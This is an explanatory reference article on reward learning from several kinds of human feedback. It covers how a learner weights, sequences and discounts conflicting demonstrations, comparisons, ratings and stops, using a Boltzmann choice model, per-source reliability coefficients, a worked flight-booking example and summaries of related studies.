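# Combining conflicting types of human feedback in one reward learner: weighting, ordering and discounting

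## How one learner reads many kinds of feedback, and what happens when they disagree

In reward learning, a machine learning system works out what a person wants from that person's behavior and judgments, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote down. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, its behavior earns a score (the reward), and training pushes it toward behavior that scores higher. The score is obvious for a board game, but for driving a car or answering a question, it is very hard to write a formula that stays sensible once a machine optimizes it. A reward learner therefore treats the right formula as unknown and human feedback as evidence about it. It usually produces a reward model, a learned function that scores behavior by how well it fits what the person wants. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which chatbot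 developers collect human judgments on pairs of answers, fit a reward model to them, and train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly.

Comparisons of this kind are only one type of feedback. In a demonstration, the person produces an example of the wanted behavior, e.g. by driving the route. A rating grades a single behavior, a correction adjusts what the machine is doing, and a stop is a press of the off switch. Instructions and rules are also feedback. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAVRL* that each type leaves gaps. Demonstrations constrain the reward only along the paths the expert took. Comparisons cover more ground but do not settle trade-offs beyond the pairs shown. Ratings rank behaviors but do not record how strong the preference was, and a stop marks something as unacceptable without showing what would have been better. These gaps are a good reason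 to use several types at once.

Different types of feedback can point to different rewards, even when one person supplies all of them. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator and later ride in simulated autonomous cars, one of which replayed their own driving without their knowledge. As passengers, they preferred a more defensive style than their own, though most believed they were choosing their own. The style they preferred was closely correlated with the style they thought was theirs (0.86), which was only loosely correlated with how they had actually driven (0.40). A learner fitted to their driving would therefore have learned a different style from one fitted to their ratings as passengers. The sample was small and the effect was clear in only two of four driving tasks, but Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues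 (2025), in *From Manual to Automated Driving*, found something similar with 28 people, who generally wanted cruise control to keep a larger gap to the car ahead than they kept themselves.

People's instructions can also conflict with their choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose between lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose between new lotteries. An agent given only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, and an agent given only the instructions predicted 71%. Choices were the better guide for about half of the participants and instructions for about a quarter, but participants who had to pick one of the two agents did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance. Asking people which source to trust may therefore not help much. A system that receives both sources without a rule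 for conflicts will still resolve them in some way, and how it does so can depend on the model. When the two sources conflicted, Anthropic's Claude followed the written instructions more often than OpenAI's GPT did.

### Feedback as a choice

To combine sources at all, a learner needs a common way to read them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supplied the one that most later work builds on. They read every piece of feedback as a choice the person made, from some set of options, of something with high reward. The probability that a person with reward r picks option c is

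P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set C.

Besides the reward, the formula has three parts. The choice set C contains everything the person could have done. The grounding function ψ maps each option, such as a sentence or a button press, to a behavior of the machine, because the reward is defined only for behavior. If an option matches many behaviors, as "avoid the rug" matches every path that stays off the rug, the formula uses their average reward. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best option.

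Comparisons fit most directly. The choice set is the two behaviors on show, and the grounding changes nothing. With two options a and b the formula reduces to

P(a over b | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(a) − r(b))))

which is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool in statistics since the 1950s and the usual way to fit reward models for chatbots. Only the difference in reward matters. At β = 1, a lead of one unit gives the better behavior a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three units gives it 95%.

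For a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory (a full course of behavior from start to finish) that the person could have produced. Nobody lists these options, so the learner has to assume them. The demonstration then counts as evidence against each of the alternatives, so a single demonstration usually rules out more rewards than a single comparison. With unlimited feedback, however, comparisons are more informative. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the set of all comparisons leaves less ambiguity than the set of all optimal demonstrations, because a demonstration bears only on trajectories with the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two trajectories.

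A stop can also be read as a choice between pressing the button and doing nothing. Doing nothing grounds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete, and pressing the button grounds to the same trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still. Because the two trajectories are identical up to the stop, the choice is evidence about what the robot was going to do next, at least where rewards add up step by step. Baur and colleagues instead model the chance of a stop as rising with the accumulated shortfall of the robot's actions so far, with older shortfalls counting for less. Under their model, the same button press is evidence about what the robot has already done. Both readings are reasonable, and they can lead the learner to infer different rewards.

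*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six types of feedback. It applies the choice model to the relative ones, such as comparisons and corrections, but fits ratings by ordinary regression on the score instead.

The formula uses exponentials because it is an instance of the Boltzmann model, which economists and psychologists also use for human choice. Jeon and colleagues justify it by supposing that a person settles for an option that is good enough, falling short of the best by some average amount. Of all the probability distributions with this average shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution makes the fewest further assumptions, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. This is a decent argument for using the model as a default, but a weaker one for using it to describe people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a person would have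 to know the value of every option exactly to choose just as the Boltzmann model predicts, which does not fit well with bounded rationality.

### Multiplying likelihoods

The formula gives a likelihood, i.e. the probability of the observed feedback if a certain reward were the true one. Suppose now that a learner has two pieces of feedback. If the errors in one have nothing to do with the errors in the other once the reward is fixed, the probability of seeing both is the product of the two likelihoods. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the learner's probability distribution over rewards after the feedback:

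posterior(r) ∝ prior(r) × P(feedback 1 | r) × P(feedback 2 | r)

Each factor can have its own choice set, grounding and β, so the factors for a demonstration and a stop can be multiplied as easily as those for two comparisons. The order in which the feedback arrives makes no difference. The likelihoods also determine how many comparisons a demonstration is worth, so nobody has to set that by hand. Baur and colleagues give this as a main reason for building their neural-network learner on the same product.

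Jeon and colleagues describe a case where the independence assumption fails. If a person could have corrected the robot but switched it off instead, the choice of feedback type is itself informative, because presumably no available correction was good enough. In a small simulated world with lava, a learner that took account of the type the person passed over lost less true reward than one that simply multiplied the likelihoods. But when the simulated person picked the feedback type at random, a learner that treated the choice as informative did considerably worse.

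### Alice and the four flights

A small example shows what multiplication does with a conflict. It adapts a case from Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, in which a software assistant has to book a flight for its owner, Alice. There are four flights:

| Flight | Price (dollars) | Duration (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 1 | 9 |
| Second cheapest | 2 | 5 |
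| Second fastest | 6 | 2 |
| Fastest | 9 | 1 |

Let the reward of a flight be minus w times its hours, minus (1 − w) times its dollars. A high w means Alice cares mostly about time. The assistant considers three values of w, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, equally likely at the start, and sets β = 1 for everything.

Alice has given two pieces of feedback. She once chose the cheapest of four flights, and she says in a comparison that she prefers the fastest flight to the cheapest. At w = 0.1, the rewards for the four flights, from cheapest to fastest, are −1.8, −2.3, −5.6 and −8.2. Their exponentials are about 0.165, 0.100, 0.004 and 0.0003, so the likelihood of her booking is the first exponential divided by the total, or 0.613. At the same w, the fastest flight's reward is 6.4 lower than the cheapest's, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives her comparison a likelihood of 1 / (1 + exp(6.4)), or about 0.002.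 The same calculations give the other columns.

| | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the booking | 0.613 | 0.109 | 0.001 |
| Likelihood of the comparison | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Product | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.001 |
| Posterior from the booking alone | 85% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Posterior from the comparison alone | 0.1% | 33% | 67% |
| Posterior from both | 2% | 96% | 2% |

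The assistant would conclude that Alice cares about money if it saw only the booking, and would lean toward thinking she cares about time if it saw only the comparison. With both, it is 96% sure that she weighs an hour and a dollar equally, so it books the two-dollar, five-hour flight, which she neither chose nor mentioned.

Neither source supports this compromise well. At w = 0.5, the cheapest and the fastest flights tie for last place. The assistant has become nearly certain of a reward under which Alice booked one of the two worst flights and then answered a question on which she had no preference. The compromise gets most of the posterior because each extreme is nearly ruled out by one source or the other. With a finer grid of eleven values of w from 0 to 1, about 94% of the posterior still falls between 0.3 and 0.7.

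More trust in the sources makes this worse. At β = 0.1 the compromise gets 35% of the posterior, barely more than its prior share. At β = 5 it gets all but about one part in ten billion, although the booking now has a probability of roughly 1 in 2,000 even under that reward. Bayes' rule ends by rescaling the products to sum to one, which hides how poorly every candidate fits the feedback. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that when the sources conflict because a model is wrong, the posterior is low everywhere before rescaling and is likely to be garbage afterwards.

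The 96% is correct if Alice really does choose with β = 1 in both settings, and a person with middling tastes will sometimes produce this pair of signals. The objection is that such high confidence is justified only if both models of Alice are accurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant keep some probability on rewards that favor each of the four flights, and ask her before booking.

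### Three causes of conflict

What the learner should do depends on why the sources disagree. There are three broad reasons, and the flights can illustrate each.

Alice may have clicked on the wrong flight. This is random error, which the Boltzmann model is designed to handle. The learner needs more feedback and a β that matches how often she slips. Errors with no consistent direction tend to cancel out, so if she books several more times, the pattern in her choices will show what she wants.

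Or she may have a systematic bias. Suppose low prices catch her eye, she books on impulse, and she regrets it every time during the nine hours. More bookings then make the assistant more confident in the wrong value of w. After five identical bookings and the one comparison, it puts 95% probability on w = 0.1, because the model cannot represent an error that repeats. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise, whereas cognitive biases push judgments in a particular direction and only in some contexts.

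*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested learners on simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. A learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the feedback and kept its prior. A learner that knew the type of bias, even without its exact strength, did better than one that assumed noise. Several biases even made behavior more informative than perfect rationality, provided that the learner modeled them correctly. For example, a short-sighted driver reacts differently depending on how much they value speed, in situations where a perfect planner would act the same regardless. Lowering β to account for a bias that the learner understands therefore wastes information.

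A person's bias is hard to identify. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a learner that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together, but a few actions often fit several combinations of the three. The learner's model of the person may not need to be perfect, however. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved two results about learning from demonstrations. The first is that in tasks with continuous actions, one can construct a person who differs from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This construction is contrived, because it alters the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the dataset. The second is that if the likelihoods are smooth and have a single clear peak, the expected squared error in the reward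 is at most a constant times the average gap between the real person and the model, so a better model of the person gives a tighter guarantee on the reward.

The third cause is a wrong model of the choice. The other three flights may have sold out before Alice booked. Her choice set then had only one member, so she was certain to book that flight whatever her tastes, and the booking's likelihood is 1 at every w. The posterior then rests on the comparison alone and puts 67% on w = 0.9. Giving the assistant the right choice set removes the conflict. Lowering the β for bookings would be a poor substitute, because it would also discount her next booking, when all four flights might be on sale.

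*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of mistake. Its example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one next to it. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a taste for flashy packaging and high prices. In simulations with randomly drawn choice sets, median regret (the true reward lost by acting on the wrong inference) was zero for every class of error. High regret was concentrated in cases where the best option was in the learner's assumed choice set but not in the person's real one, and the real set also contained options missing from the assumed set. At the extreme, the person's best available option is the worst of those the learner assumes they had, so the learner's estimate moves toward the opposite of the true reward.

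In practice, the cause of a disagreement is often unclear. The drivers in the simulator might be biased, driving more aggressively than they would endorse on reflection, which would be a reason to discount their demonstrations. Or the learner's model of the choice might be wrong, because a person can sensibly want different things when driving and when being driven. In that case, the demonstrations would be worth keeping as evidence of what people want when they drive themselves. Neither the driving data nor the ratings show which explanation is right.

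The strategies in the rest of this reference differ largely in which cause they assume:

- Weight each source by its reliability, with a separate β fitted to each feedback type. This suits random error.
- Use the sources in sequence, typically demonstrations first and comparisons to refine the result.
- Give them separate jobs, so that demonstrations train the policy (the agent's rule for acting) and comparisons train the reward.
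- Model the bias of each source explicitly and correct for it.
- Discount one source, by shrinking its influence or barring it from changing certain parameters, or discount both by widening the range of rewards that remain possible.
- Abstain: detect the disagreement, and ask or hold back instead of acting on a contested reward.

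## A separate reliability coefficient for each feedback type

If Alice books flights carelessly but answers questions carefully, the two sources should not share one β. Suppose the assistant keeps β = 1 for her comparison and lowers β to 0.1 for her booking. At β = 1, the booking was about 590 times as likely under w = 0.1 as under w = 0.9. At β = 0.1, it is less than twice as likely, so it is only weak evidence that she cares about money. The table gives the posterior and the flight with the highest expected reward for each of three settings.

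| β for the booking | β for the comparison | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | Best flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 96% | 2% | Second cheapest |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2% | 42% | 58% | Second fastest |
| 1 | 0.1 | 79% | 20% | 0.3% | Cheapest |

Alice gave the same feedback in every row. The assumed reliabilities alone decide whether she travels for five hours, two or nine.

β works as a weight because it multiplies every reward difference in the formula, so a source with β near 0 barely affects the posterior. The weight falls faster than β does. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that one comparison carries β² · p(1 − p) units of information about a reward gap, where p is the probability of the answer. If the options are closely matched, a source with β = 0.1 needs about 100 comparisons to provide as much information as a single comparison from a source with β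 = 1. An unreliable source can still prevail by volume. Lowering β also changes how the learner expects the person to behave, unlike tempering, which only reduces how much their behavior counts.

### The scale of β

A learner cannot determine β from feedback alone, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward. If the learner doubles every reward and halves every β, all the probabilities stay the same. In Alice's case, the two weights w and 1 − w sum to one, which fixes the scale. Other learners need an explicit rule to fix it. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shifts the rewards to average zero, rescales them to a standard size, and adjusts each β to compensate. When several people share the same reward, the learner can still determine the ratios between their β values from their choices, as *Relatively Rational* points out.

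β is hard to compare across feedback types because it can multiply a different quantity for each type. In their simulated control tasks, Baur and colleagues use β = 5 for both comparisons and demonstrations. For comparisons, β multiplies the average reward per step of a short segment. For demonstrations, it multiplies the total reward the person can expect after an action, so the equal values do not mean the two types are equally reliable. Leaving β out of the formula, as many earlier methods did, amounts to setting it to 1 for every type.

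### Fitting β on a known reward

Calibration is another way to fix the scale. If the reward a person is pursuing is known, only β has to be estimated, and the learner can pick the value that makes the person's feedback most likely. For example, suppose two behaviors differ by one unit of reward. A person who picks the better one 60% of the time has a β of about 0.4, and one who picks it 95% of the time has a β of about 2.9.

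*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated people in a ten-by-ten grid of colored tiles, where the reward depends on the colors the agent steps on. Each simulated person received four random calibration rewards and gave five pieces of feedback for each. The learner fitted β to these 20 responses, then inferred an unknown reward from five new ones. Each test used one feedback type (demonstrations, comparisons or stops) and compared the fitted learner with one that assumed β = 1 and one that knew the true β.

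The fitted values were off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and the fitted learner had about as little regret as the one given the true β. The default learner did much worse when the simulated person was noisier than it assumed, but barely worse when the person was more reliable.

Three propositions in the paper address this asymmetry. According to the first, if a person never errs, no reward explains their feedback better than the true one, whatever β the learner assumes. This is too strong, because the proof drops the denominator of the choice formula. A flawless Alice with w = 0.1 would book the cheapest flight, but at β = 1 that booking is more likely under w = 0 (0.73) than under w = 0.1 (0.61). It is still true, though weaker, that a flawless person's choice is always at least as likely under the true reward as it would be if they chose at random, so even a badly wrong β does not make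 the true reward fit their feedback worse than chance.

The other two propositions concern overconfidence. As β goes to infinity, the posterior excludes every reward under which the person's choice was not the best one. A learner that assumes a high β therefore becomes very confident, which is dangerous if the person makes a mistake. After a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β · d), where d is the amount of reward lost. Suppose Alice has w = 0.9 and booked the cheapest flight by accident, losing 6.4 units of reward. The likelihood of the true w is then 0.16 at β = 0.1, 0.001 at β = 1, and about 1 in 80 trillion at β = 5.

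Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a learner without a good estimate of β should err on the low side. This is sensible for a single source, but it does not carry over directly to a conflict between two, because underestimating β for one source gives the other more relative influence. In the last row of the flight table, the assistant assumes a low β for the comparison and so puts 79% probability on Alice wanting to save money.

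The damage from overestimating reliability also depends on the feedback type. Baur and colleagues tested a learner in three small grid worlds, each with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. When the comparisons were almost random (β = 0.01) but the learner assumed β = 5, it kept at least 90% of its normal performance because it had the other feedback. When only the demonstration was almost random (β = 0.1, against an assumed 10), the learner kept just 38%, 50% and 77% in the three worlds. This is probably because a demonstration contains many actions and the model treats each as a separate choice, so one bad demonstration can count as many wrong choices, each assumed to be reliable.

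### Errors with a pattern

Real people often make systematic mistakes, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated three biases. In each case the simulated person chose with β = 1 but misjudged what the options were worth. A myopic person gave too little weight to later rewards. A person with extremal bias attended to the most intense moments and neglected the rest. An optimist overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

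For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias, but regret often stayed well above that of a learner that knew the exact bias. With both biases at once, average regret was 0.37 at the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with the correct model of the person. Fitting did not help with optimism, and it made no significant difference to stops from a myopic person. Part of the gain came from using a lower β. For myopic demonstrations, lowering the default to 0.5 narrowed the gap between the default and fitted learners, and raising it to 5 widened the gap.

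Fitting β failed for several reasons. With an optimist, the best-fitting β varied across rewards, so a value calibrated on one did not transfer well to others. With extreme optimism or pessimism, the Boltzmann model did not match the behavior closely under any reward. With extreme myopia, the fitted β was stable and the model matched the behavior well, but it matched about equally well under every candidate reward, so the fit could not identify the true one. A good fit during calibration therefore does not guarantee that the learner will recover the reward, and no value of β can correct the direction of a bias.

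### Which feedback to ask for

A learner that can choose its questions also needs β to choose informative ones. A single demonstration usually rules out more rewards than a single comparison, but Ghosal and colleagues found that this depends on how reliable the person is. When they gave every feedback type the same β, demonstrations were the most informative at high values, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low ones. A noisy demonstrator can do many things that reveal little about the reward, whereas a learner can build a comparison from two options that distinguish between candidate rewards. Comparisons lose some of this advantage when the reward has many independent aspects, because a comparison may test one that the person does not care about.

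People are unlikely to be equally reliable in every type of feedback. In the next test, the simulated people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. The learner selected whichever type of feedback was expected to change its beliefs the most. It used β both to select the type and to interpret the answer, and for each step the researchers supplied either the true values or β = 1. The true values mattered most for selecting the type. They led the learner to select comparisons, and interpreting those reliable answers with β = 1 instead of 10 did little harm.

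The result changed when the true β values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the default learner assumed 10 for all three. It still asked mainly for demonstrations, the most reliable type, but treated them as far more reliable than they were. The correct β therefore mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing which type of feedback to ask for.

Ghosal and colleagues then ran a small study with seven people in the same grid world. They showed each participant five rewards in turn and collected five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. To make the demonstrations hard, they used an agent that moved six steps a second and kept sliding unless the person pressed a key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps the agent had spent on each color. To infer each reward, the learner used a β fitted on the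 other four rewards.

Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations compared with setting β = 1 (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner chose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001). The averages pool 35 trials from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence. The study also did not test a real conflict of aims, since both types of feedback concerned the same assigned reward.

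### Estimating β without an assigned reward

The main objection to calibration is that it requires a person to pursue a reward that someone else has chosen, a limitation that Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge. Telling Alice to value an hour at one dollar would test whether she can follow a scoring rule, but not how often she books on impulse when the trip is her own. The user study cannot show whether β stays the same when people pursue their own goals, because participants followed a displayed reward in both calibration and the test. Calibration seems most reasonable when errors come from the interface, as with a robot that is awkward to steer, since those errors should be similar whatever the person wants.

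The learner could instead treat β as unknown and infer it together with the reward. Ghosal and colleagues suggest this for future work, and Baur and colleagues offer it as an option but set β by hand in their own tests. With one person and little feedback, it can go badly. Suppose the assistant picks w and two non-negative values of β to make Alice's booking and comparison as likely as possible. It will choose w = 0.1, with an infinite β for the booking and a β of 0 for the comparison. This gives the booking a likelihood of 1 and the comparison 0.5, for a product of 0.5. Fitting the comparison and treating the booking as random gives a product of only 0.25, because a given flight is less likely to be picked at random from four than from two.

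If Alice repeated her answer in two more comparisons, the assistant would reverse its conclusion about which source is reliable. It would treat one source as perfect and the other as worthless, largely because of how much feedback each contained. A prior that favors moderate values of β would make these estimates less extreme, but they would then depend heavily on the prior.

Joint estimation works better with many raters who judge overlapping material, because agreement with the others is then evidence of reliability. Shejole and colleagues give each rater a β and alternate between two steps. With the β values fixed, they re-estimate the rewards, so that reliable raters have more influence. With the rewards fixed, they update each rater's β by the formula

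β = Σd / (2 · Σκd²)

where d is the reward of the option the rater chose minus the reward of the one they rejected. The factor κ is 1/4 when the model expects a close call and smaller when it expects a clear one. For someone who clicks at random, the positive and negative gaps cancel, and β falls toward 0. The method beat several baselines on real and synthetic data, and it needs no test questions with known answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) replaces β with a table for each rater, giving the chance of each label (a win, a loss or a tie) for each true answer. Such a table can represent a rater who calls almost everything a tie, which a single β cannot.

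A negative β describes a rater who systematically prefers the worse option. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses this to invert such a rater's answers instead of discarding them. But reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the formula unchanged, so the data cannot show which raters prefer the worse option. The learner starts by treating all raters as equally reliable and therefore follows the majority. It recovered the correct signs in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, but in none of the runs with one reliable rater and three adversarial ones. This limitation is serious when the sources are feedback types, because one person's demonstrations and comparisons are only two sources, and two sources that disagree have no majority.

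*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring raters by their consistency. A platform would ask the same question again later, in different words or with the options in a different order, and give less weight to people whose answers changed. This method needs neither an assigned reward nor a majority. It would mark Alice as unreliable if her bookings varied from day to day, but it would score her as perfectly reliable if a low price tempted her every time.

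### Reliability that varies with the rater and the question

A single β also assumes that a source is equally reliable in every context, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) instead make β a function of the rater's characteristics, such as age and education. They fit this function and the reward in alternating steps and fix the scale by holding the coefficient of one characteristic at 1.

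They applied the method to 42,306 comparisons built from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers. Relative to a baseline group, the estimated β was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. It was 0.08 lower for people who were unsure whether they had used one directly. Fluent English made almost no difference (0.01).

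These estimates are hard to interpret because the model assumes that everyone shares one reward. If younger participants simply wanted different answers, the model would treat their taste as unreliability and give it less weight. Similarly, fitting β to the driving data and the passenger ratings from the simulator might make one source look noisy even though each is accurate about its own situation. The language-model tests by Liu and colleagues also don't show whether a varying β beats a fixed one, since they compare ways of using the reward's uncertainty.

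Reliability can also change from one question to the next. Xing models a person with limited attention, whose β is low when the relevant difference is hard to notice. An even split between two answers may then mean either that they are equally good or that one has a serious flaw few people spotted. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in reward.

Using one coefficient for all comparisons can produce the wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. If each pair comes up equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the fitted model ranks B first, and collecting more votes would not correct this.

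Xing found a possible sign of this effect in 15,001 votes comparing language models on the public site Chatbot Arena. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes was cyclic, meaning that no single score per model could represent it, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. Pooling votes from people with different tastes could produce the same pattern.

A learner needs evidence besides a person's answers to separate β from the reward gap, and Xing suggests response time. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, the fitted β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms typically record response times, but when the person is judging a long chatbot reply, the time also depends on how long they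 took to read it.

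## Training one reward model on all feedback at once

Most reward models are now neural networks. Developers train them by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the feedback. The usual loss for one piece of feedback is the negative logarithm of its likelihood. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, multiplying likelihoods amounts to adding losses:

loss(r) = −Σ log P(feedback i | r)

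where the sum runs over every item of every type. This makes it easy to train one network on everything. It also looks as though nobody has to decide how much each source should count, because the formula contains no weights. In practice, the weights come in through details of the training setup, which papers often mention only in an appendix.

### Where the weights hide

If the learner simply adds up the loss from every item, a type of feedback with ten times as many items has about ten times the influence. This is right if each item is independent evidence, but wrong if the person keeps repeating one mistake. Some learners instead average the loss within each type and then add the averages, so the number of items no longer affects a type's influence. With Alice's five identical bookings and one comparison, the plain sum leads the assistant to book the cheapest flight. Averaging first makes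 the five bookings count as one, so she gets the five-hour compromise again.

Networks also train on small random batches, and drawing the same number of items from each source gives each item in a smaller source more weight. Suppose a learner has 10 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons, and each training step uses ten of each. Every demonstration affects every step, while a given comparison affects one step in a hundred.

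Different kinds of loss also differ in size. The loss is 0.69 when the model is undecided about a comparison, while the squared error is 9 when it misses a rating on a ten-point scale by three points. Adding the two without a coefficient amounts to assuming that ratings scatter around the model's score with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.

The assumed β still acts as a weight. At the start of training, when the model gives both options the same reward, a comparison pushes the two rewards apart with a gradient of size β/2, so raising β from 1 to 5 makes the gradient five times as large.

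### Comparing each input with nearby alternatives

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) taught a robot arm by turning three types of feedback into comparisons and adding their losses. For a demonstration, the person guides the arm by hand through the whole task. The learner makes copies of the recorded path with smooth random bends, then uses the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 to train the reward model to score the original above each copy. For a correction, the person pushes the arm during part of its motion, and the learner trains the model to score the corrected stretch above both the robot's original motion and bent copies of the correction. When the person ranks paths, the rankings already provide comparisons, so the learner doesn't need to generate alternatives.

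The learner retrains three networks on the summed loss after each new input. It then finds the path with the highest average reward by numerical optimization instead of the long trial and error of reinforcement learning.

In this design, the weight of each feedback type depends on how many comparisons it contributes. If the learner makes 20 bent copies of a demonstration, that demonstration adds 20 terms to the loss, while a single comparison from the person adds one. Mehta and Losey point out that these numbers adjust the relative weights, and they weighted all three types equally in their experiments. But the copies are not new evidence from the person, so the likelihoods no longer determine how many comparisons a demonstration is worth.

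The bent copies can also reinforce a bias. Mehta and Losey give the example of a teacher who cannot reach across the table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal. Each bent copy that goes a little further counts as a worse path, so the reward model learns that stopping short is correct. The same teacher could still compare two paths that both cross the table. Mehta and Losey suggest that a learner could use such differences between feedback types to work out which are biased, but they did not build one.

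Mixing feedback types helped when the feedback was consistent. In a simulation with two tasks, each of 15 simulated people gave six inputs, whatever the mix. The learner that received all three types had significantly lower regret than versions that received only one or two. This is decent evidence for variety, since the number of inputs was fixed, but timing may have contributed because the demonstrations arrived all at once, while each correction responded to what the robot had just learned.

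Fifteen real participants then taught the arm one of three tasks, using this method and three others. This method had lower regret than two of the others on every task, and lower regret than the third, which imitates the person directly, on one task. None of the other methods received the same inputs as this one. Two got six demonstrations and the other got two demonstrations and four comparisons, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from mixing feedback and how much came from the rest of the method.

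More feedback can also make a learner worse if its reward model leaves out something the person cares about. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people whose rewards depended on three features, such as the arm's height above the table. A Bayesian learner given all three features did better than the neural network. When it had only two, its performance fell as more comparisons came in, because it fit every answer using only those two.

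### Separate reward models, combined afterwards

A developer can also train one reward model per feedback type and combine their outputs. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* does this for six types: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for groups of similar situations) and comparisons between such groups. For demonstrations, the model learns to score expert behavior above random behavior. Each model trains on about 10,000 items. One version of the combined reward is the plain average of the six predictions. The other gives more weight to predictions with less uncertainty, measured by the spread of predictions within a small ensemble for each type.

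Training a separate model on each type of feedback removes some of the hidden weights, because the size of one loss cannot affect another model's training. But the scale of each model's outputs then matters when they are averaged. Suppose the assistant fits one reward to Alice's booking, with w = 0.1, and another to her comparison, with w = 0.9. Their average is the reward with w = 0.5, so the assistant books the five-hour compromise flight again. If the first model's rewards are ten times as large, that model still picks the same flight on its own, but the average favors the cheapest flight. Since comparisons alone do not determine the scale, someone has to choose a common scale for the models.

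Weighting by uncertainty does not correct bias. The spread within an ensemble shows how tightly the data constrain a prediction, and a large set of consistently biased feedback can constrain it very tightly. If Alice booked the cheapest flight on impulse a thousand times, the networks trained on her bookings would make similar predictions, and their reward would get a high weight.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the ensemble matched the best single feedback type and did significantly better than the average single type. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, it performed at or below that average. The sources did not have different aims, since all the simulated feedback came from the same true reward or from experts trained on it. The ensemble may have failed because very different reward functions can each produce good behavior, and averaging two of them need not give a third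 that works. Some agents came close to expert performance with a learned reward that correlated poorly with the true one. Preliminary tests suggested that combining only some of the six feedback types worked better than combining all of them.

### Feedback as partial orderings

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, proposed a method called LEOPARD that trains a single reward model on comparisons, good demonstrations and bad demonstrations. It represents each piece of feedback as a partial ordering, i.e. a list of which behaviors rank above which others, where some pairs may have no ranking. For each behavior i that has others below it, the likelihood is

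P(i) = exp(β · r(i)) / (exp(β · r(i)) + Σ exp(β · r(k)))

where the sum runs over every behavior k ranked below i. With one behavior below, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Good demonstrations rank above everything the agent has done so far, and bad ones rank below it. If the person also ranks the demonstrations among themselves, those rankings join the same ordering.

Training cycles through fitting the reward model, training the agent on it, and collecting new comparisons of the agent's behavior. Each demonstration is therefore compared with behaviors that actually occurred. Brown and colleagues argue that comparing a demonstration only with small variations of itself, as Mehta and Losey do, loses the information that it is also better than most behaviors that are very different from it.

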